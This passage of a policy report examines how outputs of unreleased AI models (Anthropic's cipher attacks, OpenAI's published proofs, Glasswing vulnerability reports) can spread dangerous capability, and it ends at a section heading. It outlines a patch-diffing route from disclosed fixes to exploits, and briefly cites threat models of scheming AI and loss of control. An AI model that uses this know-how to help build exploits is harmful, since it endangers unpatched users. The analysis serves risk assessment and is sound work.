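# Misuse Risk from the Research Outputs of Unreleased AI Models

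## How a model that is never released can still spread capability

Misuse risk from research outputs is the chance that something an AI model made, such as a paper, bug report, biological design or piece of code, helps someone who never had access to the model do harm. It arises because a developer can publish or ship a model's work without releasing the model. Safety policy at AI companies mostly concerns the release of models to customers. Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards (training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters and monitoring). If the tests go badly, the developer can withhold the model or share it only with a few trusted partners. These measures control who can make requests to the model, but not where its outputs go.

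### Models at work before anyone can buy them

Companies often run their strongest models on their own work for weeks or months before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly, to cover any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research, evaluations or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. For the risk from research outputs, models available only inside the company matter most, because a paper written with a model that anyone can query gives outsiders little that they couldn't get by asking the model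 themselves.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented case. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours reviewing whether it might damage the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic had never done such a review for a new model before. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but did not release it. Because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, Anthropic offered it only to partners, for defensive security work. Anthropic's announcement of the scheme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside launch partners and mentions over 40 further organisations.

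On the same day, Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that the unreleased model had found and software makers had already patched. In some cases, it also published how to exploit them. By June, the partners had also found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Some models have stayed in-house for much longer than six weeks. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months and its speech model, Voice Engine, for over a year. They expect these periods to lengthen, because a company that can automate its own researchers may earn more by keeping a model than by selling it, and because competitors can't learn from a model they never see. One company, Safe Superintelligence, plans no product short of superintelligence, which suggests that it will keep every earlier model internal. If this forecast is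 right, outsiders will encounter the strongest models mainly through their published outputs.

### Having the answer and having the model

A person with direct access to a model can ask it anything, and when a step fails, they can describe the failure and ask again as often as they need. A research artifact, meaning anything a model produces that people can use without the model, contains the answer to one question, which somebody else chose, and people can't ask it for help when a step fails. For most harmful projects, that makes it much less useful than the model itself.

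*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes between sharing AI software as information and letting people use it as a tool without giving them a copy. A developer who lets people use the tool can require a login, monitor use, block people who break the rules and remove a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Once the developer shares the software as information, it can't take it back or stop recipients from passing it on. Shevlane was writing about models and their code, but the reasoning also applies fairly well to a paper or an exploit, which should concern developers of unreleased models.

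He adds that "how-to" information poses its own difficulty, because no part of a working method serves only good ends. A government, by contrast, can disclose how many warheads it has and keep other facts private. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had a complete chatbot, while the rest had one that couldn't reply.

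The distinction between artifact and access blurs in one case, a model trained on another model's outputs. Such a model is an artifact, but people can also query it. Anyone who downloads it can keep it permanently, like any other file, and has much of the flexibility of a tool.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the case that an unreleased model can spread dangerous capability runs like this:

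1. The model produces results that people outside the company could not yet produce.
2. Some of those results leave the company.
3. Some of the results that leave help a person who wants to do harm.
4. The restrictions on the model do not travel with its results.

So keeping the model in does not keep all of its dangerous capability in.

It is an empirical question whether an unreleased model is ahead of what outsiders have, whether its results get out, and whether they help a misuser. The answers differ between software and biology, and they go out of date as public models improve. In software security, at least, results from unreleased models have clearly reached outsiders.

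A model's safeguards do not carry over to the research it produces. Its tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of its trained parameters, and the filters and monitors run on the company's servers, so a PDF of the results has none of these protections. The developer can restrict the result itself by delaying it, cutting details or sending it to a short list of people, but someone has to make that decision separately for each result.

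For the argument to hold, a single result has to be new, published and useful to a misuser. Finding a separate example for each premise isn't enough. Suppose a company publishes a mathematical proof that no one else could have found, and a bug report that would help a criminal but that any public model could have written. Neither spreads dangerous capability, because the proof is harmless and the bug report isn't new. The main dispute is over how often one result meets all three conditions, and the four premises can't settle it because they establish at most that some leakage occurs.

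### Who has made this argument

Parts of this argument appear in several places. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), comes close to the first premise. It says that internal systems may be well ahead of public ones, particularly in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology, and concludes that thieves and saboteurs will want them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, which evaluates frontier models, argues more broadly that testing a model just before release misses harms from merely possessing or using it. It lists theft, misuse by employees and AI that pursues goals of its own. It comes closest to discussing outputs when it warns that thieves could use stolen "algorithmic secrets" to build their own models, but this covers only outputs that leave the company through a break-in.

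Stix and colleagues come closest to this conclusion. They warn that society may have to deal with "spill-over effects", including security vulnerabilities, from capabilities developed behind closed doors. But they examine only two scenarios, loss of control over a scheming AI and a company's undetected accumulation of power, and put misuse outside their scope. They mention misuse only in passing, by rogue employees, outside intruders and people who abuse a public interface.

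*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the AI Futures blog, argues mainly that a large gap between internal and public models leaves society unprepared and concentrates power. On misuse, it concedes that holding a model back probably helps in the near term, but it calls the medium-term effect unclear and the long-term effect likely bad. The near-term concession assumes that misuse happens through public deployment. If a model's research outputs also spread capability, delay provides less safety than the post suggests.

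None of these works joins the four premises into one argument. Shevlane claims that information can't be recalled, and the others claim that internal models are ahead, but none of them covers the step in between, which is ordinary publication by well-meaning people.

The gap is clearest in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that must report on internal use under new laws. It lists two threat vectors: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an insider, such as an employee or contractor, who abuses privileged access. Either can lead to three harmful outcomes: sabotage of the company's AI research, catastrophic misuse by people inside the company, and an unauthorised copy of the model's weights. The scheme does not include a research team that publishes a paper in good faith.

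Delaney and colleagues chose their two vectors because both already appear in the commitments that AI companies signed at the Seoul summit in 2024 and in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They cover only intentional or goal-directed harm, which excludes a model's accidental errors. They also exclude outside hackers, because stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one. These reasons are sensible, but none of them applies to published results, and the paper gives no reason for leaving those out.

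The most likely explanation is that the framework considers means, motive and opportunity only for threats inside the company. But an outside reader can misuse published research even if nobody inside the company has a bad motive. In the guide, Delaney and colleagues want developers to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what public systems already pose, and a company could also apply the same test to each thing it publishes.

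Charnock and colleagues leave a similar gap. Their model disclosure table covers capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It includes whether internal models are related to public ones, for instance by distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but has no entry for anything else that leaves the developer. These writers don't argue that outputs are a minor risk, though that may be true and they may have been right to focus on other topics.

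### Sorting what leaves

A bug report and a training method may be dangerous in different ways, if either is dangerous. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the harms of true information by the form in which the information spreads, and four of its categories are useful for classifying artifacts.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. Exploit code and model weights are data hazards, and withholding the details removes most of the danger. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. Bostrom's example is growing bacteria across an antibiotic gradient so that they evolve resistance, and that one sentence may be all a prepared person needs. Sometimes merely showing that something can be done is enough to start others working on it. A training trick that fits in one paragraph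 is an idea hazard, so redacting details does little to reduce the danger.

An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of possible methods to search through, and anything that points to the effective ones saves them work. A model's ranking of old, published flaws might do this without containing any new facts. Bostrom warns that conspicuous secrecy can have the same effect, since an adversary may infer that whatever someone is hiding must be valuable.

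Bostrom's term "template hazard" covers the risk from things people copy without anyone spelling them out, such as a firm's way of working or a bad role model's behavior. The term can reasonably be extended to distillation, in which a student model is trained on another model's outputs, though this is some way from what he had in mind in 2011. The student can pick up traits that are never stated in the training data, so a reviewer who reads the data line by line may find nothing to remove.

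One artifact can be several of these at once. On 7 April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details for flaws that had no fix yet. The hash lets Anthropic prove later that it had the details, without revealing them now. This removes the data hazard. But in the same announcement, Anthropic told readers that the major operating systems and browsers all contained such flaws and that an AI model could find them. It is hard to say how much this helped attackers, who presumably already assumed that the flaws existed.

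Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. This matters for AI outputs because a false bug report wastes a maintainer's time but gives an attacker nothing to exploit. An unreliable model is therefore a less serious source of hazards than its volume of output suggests, until somebody checks the results and publishes the correct ones.

### Four questions for every channel

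An output channel is any route by which an artifact reaches people who have no direct access to the model behind it. The same four questions apply to each channel: what gets out, who can use it, what they gain, and how soon they would have had it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) studied whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, and their paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, provides most of what is needed to answer these questions.

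Published research outputs can range from a bare result to code, a dataset, a trained network or an easy-to-use tool. The more finished the output, the less skill someone needs to misuse it. Shevlane and Dafoe caution that withholding a paper's code is only a partial barrier, since publication often prompts other people to write the code.

An attacker's ability to use a research result depends on their "absorption capacity", which means noticing the work, understanding it and having whatever else the job requires. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to have found it themselves. A well-funded state programme may be above this zone and a lone amateur below it. Public AI models presumably bring less skilled people into the zone, because they can explain a hard paper to someone who could not have followed it in 2020.

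The artifact gives attackers uplift, an increase over what they could already do. It may also help defenders, and the balance depends on whether a defence exists and how quickly it spreads. A software patch can go out automatically within weeks, but some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine, and publishing more about how to make such a virus does little for the people it would infect. Defensive work can also help attackers, as when the design of a detector shows them how to avoid it.

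The counterfactual window is the time between an artifact's release and the date when attackers could have had the same result anyway. Without the release, an attacker might discover the result alone, get it from another attacker or read it in somebody else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ignore the last possibility when deciding whether to publish. If every group assumes that a rival will publish soon, every group will publish, so each should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. That is a good rule for deciding whether to publish, but a measure of exposure has to count the rival's paper, because that paper would also give attackers the result.

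The advantage from an unreleased model's outputs can also end when a newer model is released. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had issued a system card for a newer model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use with safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners. On 6 October, it opened advanced cyber capabilities, with fewer blocks, to security professionals who qualify. Those dates suggest a lead of months for legitimate customers. For a misuser whom the released model refuses, an artifact from the unreleased model may keep its value long after the successor goes on sale.

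## Published papers and proofs

Anthropic and OpenAI both published mathematics by unreleased models in 2026. Anthropic's papers look more worrying at first because they describe attacks on cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. OpenAI's release was far larger and was mostly pure mathematics.

### Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and AES

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's researchers had found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had offered only to selected partners. The model had already found flaws in cryptographic software where programmers had implemented a sound algorithm badly.

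HAWK is a digital signature scheme. The signer uses a private key that only they hold, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Browsers rely on such schemes to confirm that a website is genuine. An attacker who works out the private key can sign anything in the owner's name, so a scheme's security depends on how much computing it takes to find the key. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. It is a third-round candidate in a selection process that NIST, the US standards agency, opened in 2022, and it had survived two years of expert review.

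HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found that way. Mythos Preview found one that speeds up the search for the private key. For HAWK-256, a small key size, the search now takes 2^38 operations instead of the 2^64 cryptographers had expected, about 67 million times fewer. The work still grows exponentially with key size, so larger keys remain impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but the scheme would then lose much of its appeal.

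Finding and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at API prices. Several copies of the model worked together, supervised by a researcher who knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. The researcher mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work.

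The other main target was AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, in which both sides share the same key. AES encrypts data by applying the same function repeatedly. Each application is called a round, and AES-128 has ten. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds, known as reduced-round ciphers, to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview improved the best previous attack on a seven-round version.

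Attacks of this type save time by storing a huge table of intermediate results and looking values up in it. At one stage, the older attack had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. The model devised a fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that stays the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model also found ways to save time elsewhere in the attack. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the older one, depending on how one measures the running time.

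Neither attack threatens systems in use. HAWK is only a candidate, and according to Anthropic no production software has to change. The AES attack works against seven rounds, not the full ten. It also assumes that the attacker can have about 2^105 chosen messages (roughly 4 × 10^31) encrypted under the secret key, which is more than anyone could ever collect.

Anthropic also described newer attacks that it had not finished checking. The most striking one targets LEA, an internationally standardized cipher for low-power devices.

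| Target | What the attack covers | Earlier best | New result | Published in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Full scheme at a small key size | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations | Paper and code |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | Earlier attack of the same type | 200 to 800 times faster | Paper and reasoning record |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 plaintext pairs, 2^86 work | Under 2^30 plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop | Summary only |
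| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 plaintext pairs, 2^90 decryptions | Practical key recovery | Summary only |

### What readers got

Anthropic sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's authors in June. It gave advance copies to US government and industry partners, and notified NIST's public mailing list when it released the results. The release included both papers in full, code that demonstrates the HAWK attack, and a record of the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) from the session in which it came up with the Möbius Bridge. It also included CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark built with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin, which packages many ciphers so that others can test how well language models attack them.

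The HAWK code would be a serious data hazard if people used HAWK to protect anything valuable. For now, its main use is to show NIST and the designers that the proposed keys are too weak. The AES paper gives cryptanalysts a technique they may be able to extend, but its constant-factor speed-up against seven rounds doesn't weaken the full cipher, which has remained secure since NIST adopted it in 2001.

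Anthropic's account of its method might be useful to more people than the attacks themselves. At first, the model declined to work on AES on the grounds that any improvement was impossible. The researcher wrote that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and the model then rebuilt its own setup to look for new ideas. When the researcher moved it on to seven rounds of AES, it worked for three days and produced several hundred million tokens (the word fragments in which models write). It received only three substantive prompts in that time, mostly telling it to stop looking for easy wins. Anthropic published those prompts without correcting their typos.

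The lesson that encouragement helps is a small idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, and it probably works on other models and ciphers. But applying it still requires a very capable model and, at these prices, about $100,000. A group with those resources would probably have discovered the lesson on its own.

The reasoning record is harder to judge. It shows the model reviewing what earlier agents had found, then proposing and rejecting several transforms before reaching the one that worked. Published papers usually leave out failed attempts, and reading about them could save a specialist time. A beginner would learn very little from the record. Developers can also train other models on records like this, which may matter more than what any human reader learns.

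Anthropic announced the LEA result but withheld the method. Other cryptanalysts now know that a practical attack on 13 rounds exists, but the remaining 11 rounds make the announcement fairly safe.

All of this was easy to publish because none of it broke anything in use. Anthropic leaves open how researchers should respond if a model finds an attack with immediate real-world impact, and it wants academia, government and industry to help answer that question. Telling the designers first, as Anthropic did with HAWK, would help less in that case. A software maker can ship a patch, but replacing a cipher means changing every product that contains it, including devices that nobody will ever update. Replacing it also wouldn't protect encrypted traffic that an attacker had already recorded. Even if the announcement of an attack gave no details, other well-funded groups would learn from it where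 to look.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted on GitHub 722 mathematics manuscripts from an internal model that it had neither released nor named. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems during an evaluation. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which may contain several proofs or consequences of one proposed discovery. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt.

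Most of the published papers and proofs have no evident misuse. *New Math from OpenAI*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), lists the main claims, which include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (about the limits of approximate solutions to hard computing problems), a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis on prime numbers, and faster ways to multiply matrices and whole numbers. The post also includes applications from an AI-written list, such as fusion research, body scanners and safety checks for self-driving cars. Anthropic has published similar work, also with no evident criminal use, in which an unreleased research version of Claude improved a long-standing bound related to the Riemann hypothesis.

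Cryptography is the most obvious possible exception, since much of it depends on number theory. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports suggestions that AI could undermine cryptography, but as a concern about frontier models in general. Among the headline results, the partial Riemann result probably comes closest to being useful for an attack. It gives computers a fast way to find square roots modulo a prime without random guesses, but they can already do this quickly with random guesses, so an attacker gains almost nothing. Faster matrix multiplication could in principle speed up attacks that involve solving very large systems of equations, but a commentator quoted by thezvi says nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

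None of the best-known results is an attack on a cipher. To rule out an attack among the rest, a cryptographer would have to review all 372 families, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI withheld any results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published the results it judged significant enough. That leaves more than 3,600 problems with no published result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has released no data on which problems the model failed to solve. Some of the 3,600 may be minor successes, and a few could be results that the company thought unwise to share, though there is no particular reason to think so. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants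 OpenAI to publish the failures because open science requires it. A complete list would also show outsiders whether any results were missing, although a missing entry for an attack on a particular cipher would be a fairly strong hint that the model had found one.

### Norms that favour openness

OpenAI received advice on how to publish. In September, it claimed that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and many mathematicians objected to how it handled the announcement. It then approached several of them about an advisory board. Those mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026), another member, writes that they take no payment and have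 signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

The group surveyed mathematicians, received over 600 replies and issued its advice on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If they do so anyway, they should release significant results as soon as possible and pay for the work of understanding them. Where a mathematician fully understands a result, the usual route of preprint, peer review and talks applies. For results that nobody yet understands, the group wants the company to:

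- search the literature and cite earlier sources of the ideas, even if the model found them independently;
- write each proof up as a readable paper, in a repository that no AI company controls;
- name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalize the proof where possible, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check each step;
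- explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve.

OpenAI followed some of this. It published reasoning summaries for ten families and said how many problems it had posed, but it used its own GitHub repository. Engadget reports that it did not release the prompts or the computing time for individual problems. But one line of a prompt has circulated, which thezvi reports told the model to produce a complete solution even to problems that count as unsolved. Anthropic's researcher used much the same trick on AES.

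AGMAI's advice makes sense for pure mathematics, where the main worries are credit, accuracy and whether people understand the subject. But none of its three guiding principles makes an exception for results that could do harm. A company that applied them to a working attack on a cipher in use would quickly publish a clear account with the prompts and reasoning attached, revealing the method as well as the result. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers weeks of private notice, which is a better approach for such cases. AGMAI's opening request, that companies not test advanced mathematics on closed models, would avoid the problem altogether because there would be no such results to leak. OpenAI has not agreed to this and plans to keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics and other sciences.

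### How soon others would have had the results

These papers added little risk if outsiders were about to find the same things anyway. The evidence from HAWK is mixed. Experts had missed the weakness for two years, which suggests people working unaided might have missed it for a good while longer. But the theory behind the attack was already in print, and the person guiding the model had no special knowledge of lattices.

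Public models had also improved by then. Claude Fable 5 was available from June, and Anthropic credits it with resolving the Jacobian Conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in July. An outsider with enough money could perhaps have found the HAWK attack with Fable 5, if its safeguards allowed that much work on breaking cryptography, but it is unclear whether anyone would have tried.

The evidence for the OpenAI manuscripts is more direct, but anecdotal. A user quoted by thezvi says that agents running on Opus 5.5, Astra and 5.6 Sol, all models from outside the internal programme, had already solved some of the problems. The user gives no count and wonders what share needed the internal model. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers who spoke to The Verge found that some of the work repeated results other people had already completed, so the uplift from those manuscripts, at least, is zero.

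The lead can be short, as it was with Astra. Over the summer, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an internal version's solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main question for at least a decade. The tokens needed would have cost roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. By October, the user with the agents was running Astra. OpenAI says it is also working on a responsible release of the newer model, but it has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

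These examples suggest that a typical published proof appears months, rather than years, earlier than it otherwise would have. That is reassuring about the average paper but much less so about a rare dangerous one, because attackers with a few months' head start against a cipher that people depend on could do a great deal of damage.

### Who can check the results

Another reason to doubt the danger is that nobody yet knows how many of the OpenAI proofs are correct. A false proof is of no use to an attacker, and few people have the expertise to check them.

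The sources disagree on how much of the work a computer has checked. About 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports 300 results, which would also be about 42% of 722. Hindustan Times counts only 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34%. The difference may come from counting manuscripts in one case and problems in the other.

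OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with spotting the error. The repository keeps earlier versions public, so readers can still access the withdrawn manuscripts.

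Specialists have found the material slow to work through. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

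Anthropic also found verification to be a bottleneck. The model took a week to find its AES attack, and two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic estimates that its staff spent several hundred hours learning the subject, checking the claim and preparing the paper. It predicts that academic cryptography will soon have more AI results than people can validate. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in late October, recommends supplementing existing practice with formal proof and building curated repositories. Both would make sound results easier to find, including for readers who want to misuse them.

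The difficulty of checking an attack is less of a barrier to misuse than it looks, because practical attacks are much easier to test. The AES attack was hard to verify because nobody can run it, which also means nobody can use it. But Anthropic could run the HAWK attack from start to finish, and it tests the attack on 13-round LEA by picking a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. A criminal with a working attack on a real cipher could test it the same way in an afternoon, without reading the proof.

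## Vulnerability reports and security patches

Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and AES break nothing that people use. Flaws in ordinary software are a more immediate problem, because people are already running the software when a model finds the flaw. The finding could help an attacker who has no access to the model in four steps:

1. A restricted model finds a flaw, and someone tells the software's maintainers.
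2. The maintainers write a patch and publish it.
3. An attacker compares the old version with the new one to see what changed, which shows where the flaw was.
4. The attacker uses an ordinary model to build an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) and attacks people who haven't updated yet.

An attacker can work out the vulnerability from the patch without seeing the model's report. Maintainers have to publish the patch because their users need it.

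A flaw is a zero-day while the maintainers don't know about it, and an N-day once someone has disclosed or fixed it. Attackers have compared patched and unpatched versions for decades, but this used to be slow work for specialists, which gave people time to update. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, cites the WannaCry worm, which struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and a flaw called Citrix Bleed, for which a public exploit took about two weeks in 2023. It also cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

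### What Project Glasswing has found

Project Glasswing, the scheme for sharing Mythos Preview with selected partners, began with about 50 partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In October, it made the scheme part of its programme for vetted security professionals.

In its May update, Anthropic reported that one partner, Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. It also reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model.

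The October totals are much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these have been rated critical or high so far. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, the partner data came from only 33 organisations, and over 9,300 patches were out. Because one patch can fix several flaws, these numbers don't give an exact repair rate, but most of the flaws probably had no fix yet. Outsiders have little way to check the partners' survey data.

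The open-source figures are easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source projects. In May, Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
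| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Some maintainers fix bugs without telling anyone, so the true share is probably higher. The counts cover every Claude model, including those sold to the public, so they overstate what the restricted models contributed.

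VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, gives a much lower figure, 217 fixes, and calls the result a "staggering failure". Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 on the dashboard covers every patch Anthropic knows about. By either count, Claude finds flaws far faster than people fix them.

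A later case involves an unreleased research model that only Anthropic can use. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* reports that the model found flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux and built working exploits in laboratory tests. The work on Chrome led to 62 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, all rated high or critical. Anthropic reported the flaws to the vendors before publishing and says fixes are available. Nobody has independently repeated the tests. These findings complete the first two steps of the chain.

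### Disclosure periods and hashes

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. Anthropic follows the industry's usual timetable, publishing details 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The 45 days are meant to give users time to update, but the delay only hinders attackers who need the published details. Attackers who can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch can start work on an exploit as soon as the patch appears.

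In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of the write-up so that it can later prove it had the finding, as it did for unpatched flaws in April. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. When Anthropic releases the write-up, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published string to check that the write-up hasn't been changed.

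The Anthropic ledger held 7,349 of these entries on 2 November. Each one starts as a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has told the maintainer, it adds the severity and the date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. Until then, the ledger isn't much help to an attacker, because it shows only that some project has a serious bug.

The commitment dates are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* lists a commitment date of 15 February, but the hashed file gives its own creation date as 14 May, when the fix had already been public for three months. A hash can only prove to outsiders that Anthropic had a finding by the time they could first see the hash. This matters for deciding who gets credit but makes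 little difference to attackers.

### Maintainers who can't keep up

The disclosure timetable depends on someone being available to write the patch. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. According to Anthropic, a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers have asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

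Anthropic has also struggled to check the findings before sending them. It pays six outside security firms to reproduce the bugs, and they have confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check, some because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service for open-source projects. VulnCheck points out that the service shifts validation to the maintainers.

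The early results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were poor. Of 34 published reports, curl's maintainers confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected 19. The other nine were awaiting a decision. The confirmed share is far below 94.2%, but the two figures measure different things. The security firms count a bug as real even if the maintainer would never fix it, while curl's maintainers were deciding whether each report described a security problem. Rejected reports don't help attackers directly, but they take up time that maintainers could spend on patches.

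Many reports have gone well past the 90-day limit without a known fix. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws in that first batch, 967 of those reports would have gone more than five months without a known fix. Some will be false alarms, duplicates or bugs that someone fixed quietly. But if Anthropic applied the deadline strictly, it could end up publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws that attackers could use. The dashboard doesn't show how many flaws Anthropic has published without a fix. Deadlines were meant to pressure companies that ignore bug reports, and they work much less well on volunteers who have more reports than they can handle.

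Anthropic also has a list of confirmed flaws that it hasn't reported yet. The firms have confirmed 6,009 findings, of which Anthropic has reported 1,862 after review. The remaining 4,000 or so include bugs that other people had already reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real ones are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. An intruder who stole that list would learn much more from it than from the public ledger.

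Other people may be finding the same bugs in the meantime. VulnCheck reports that the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, and Garrity thinks this means others are finding the bugs first. If he is right, many of these flaws would have become known soon anyway, and the model adds less risk. But Anthropic also merges its own repeated entries, as it did with the February finding above, so it's unclear how many duplicates came from other people.

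### From patch to exploit

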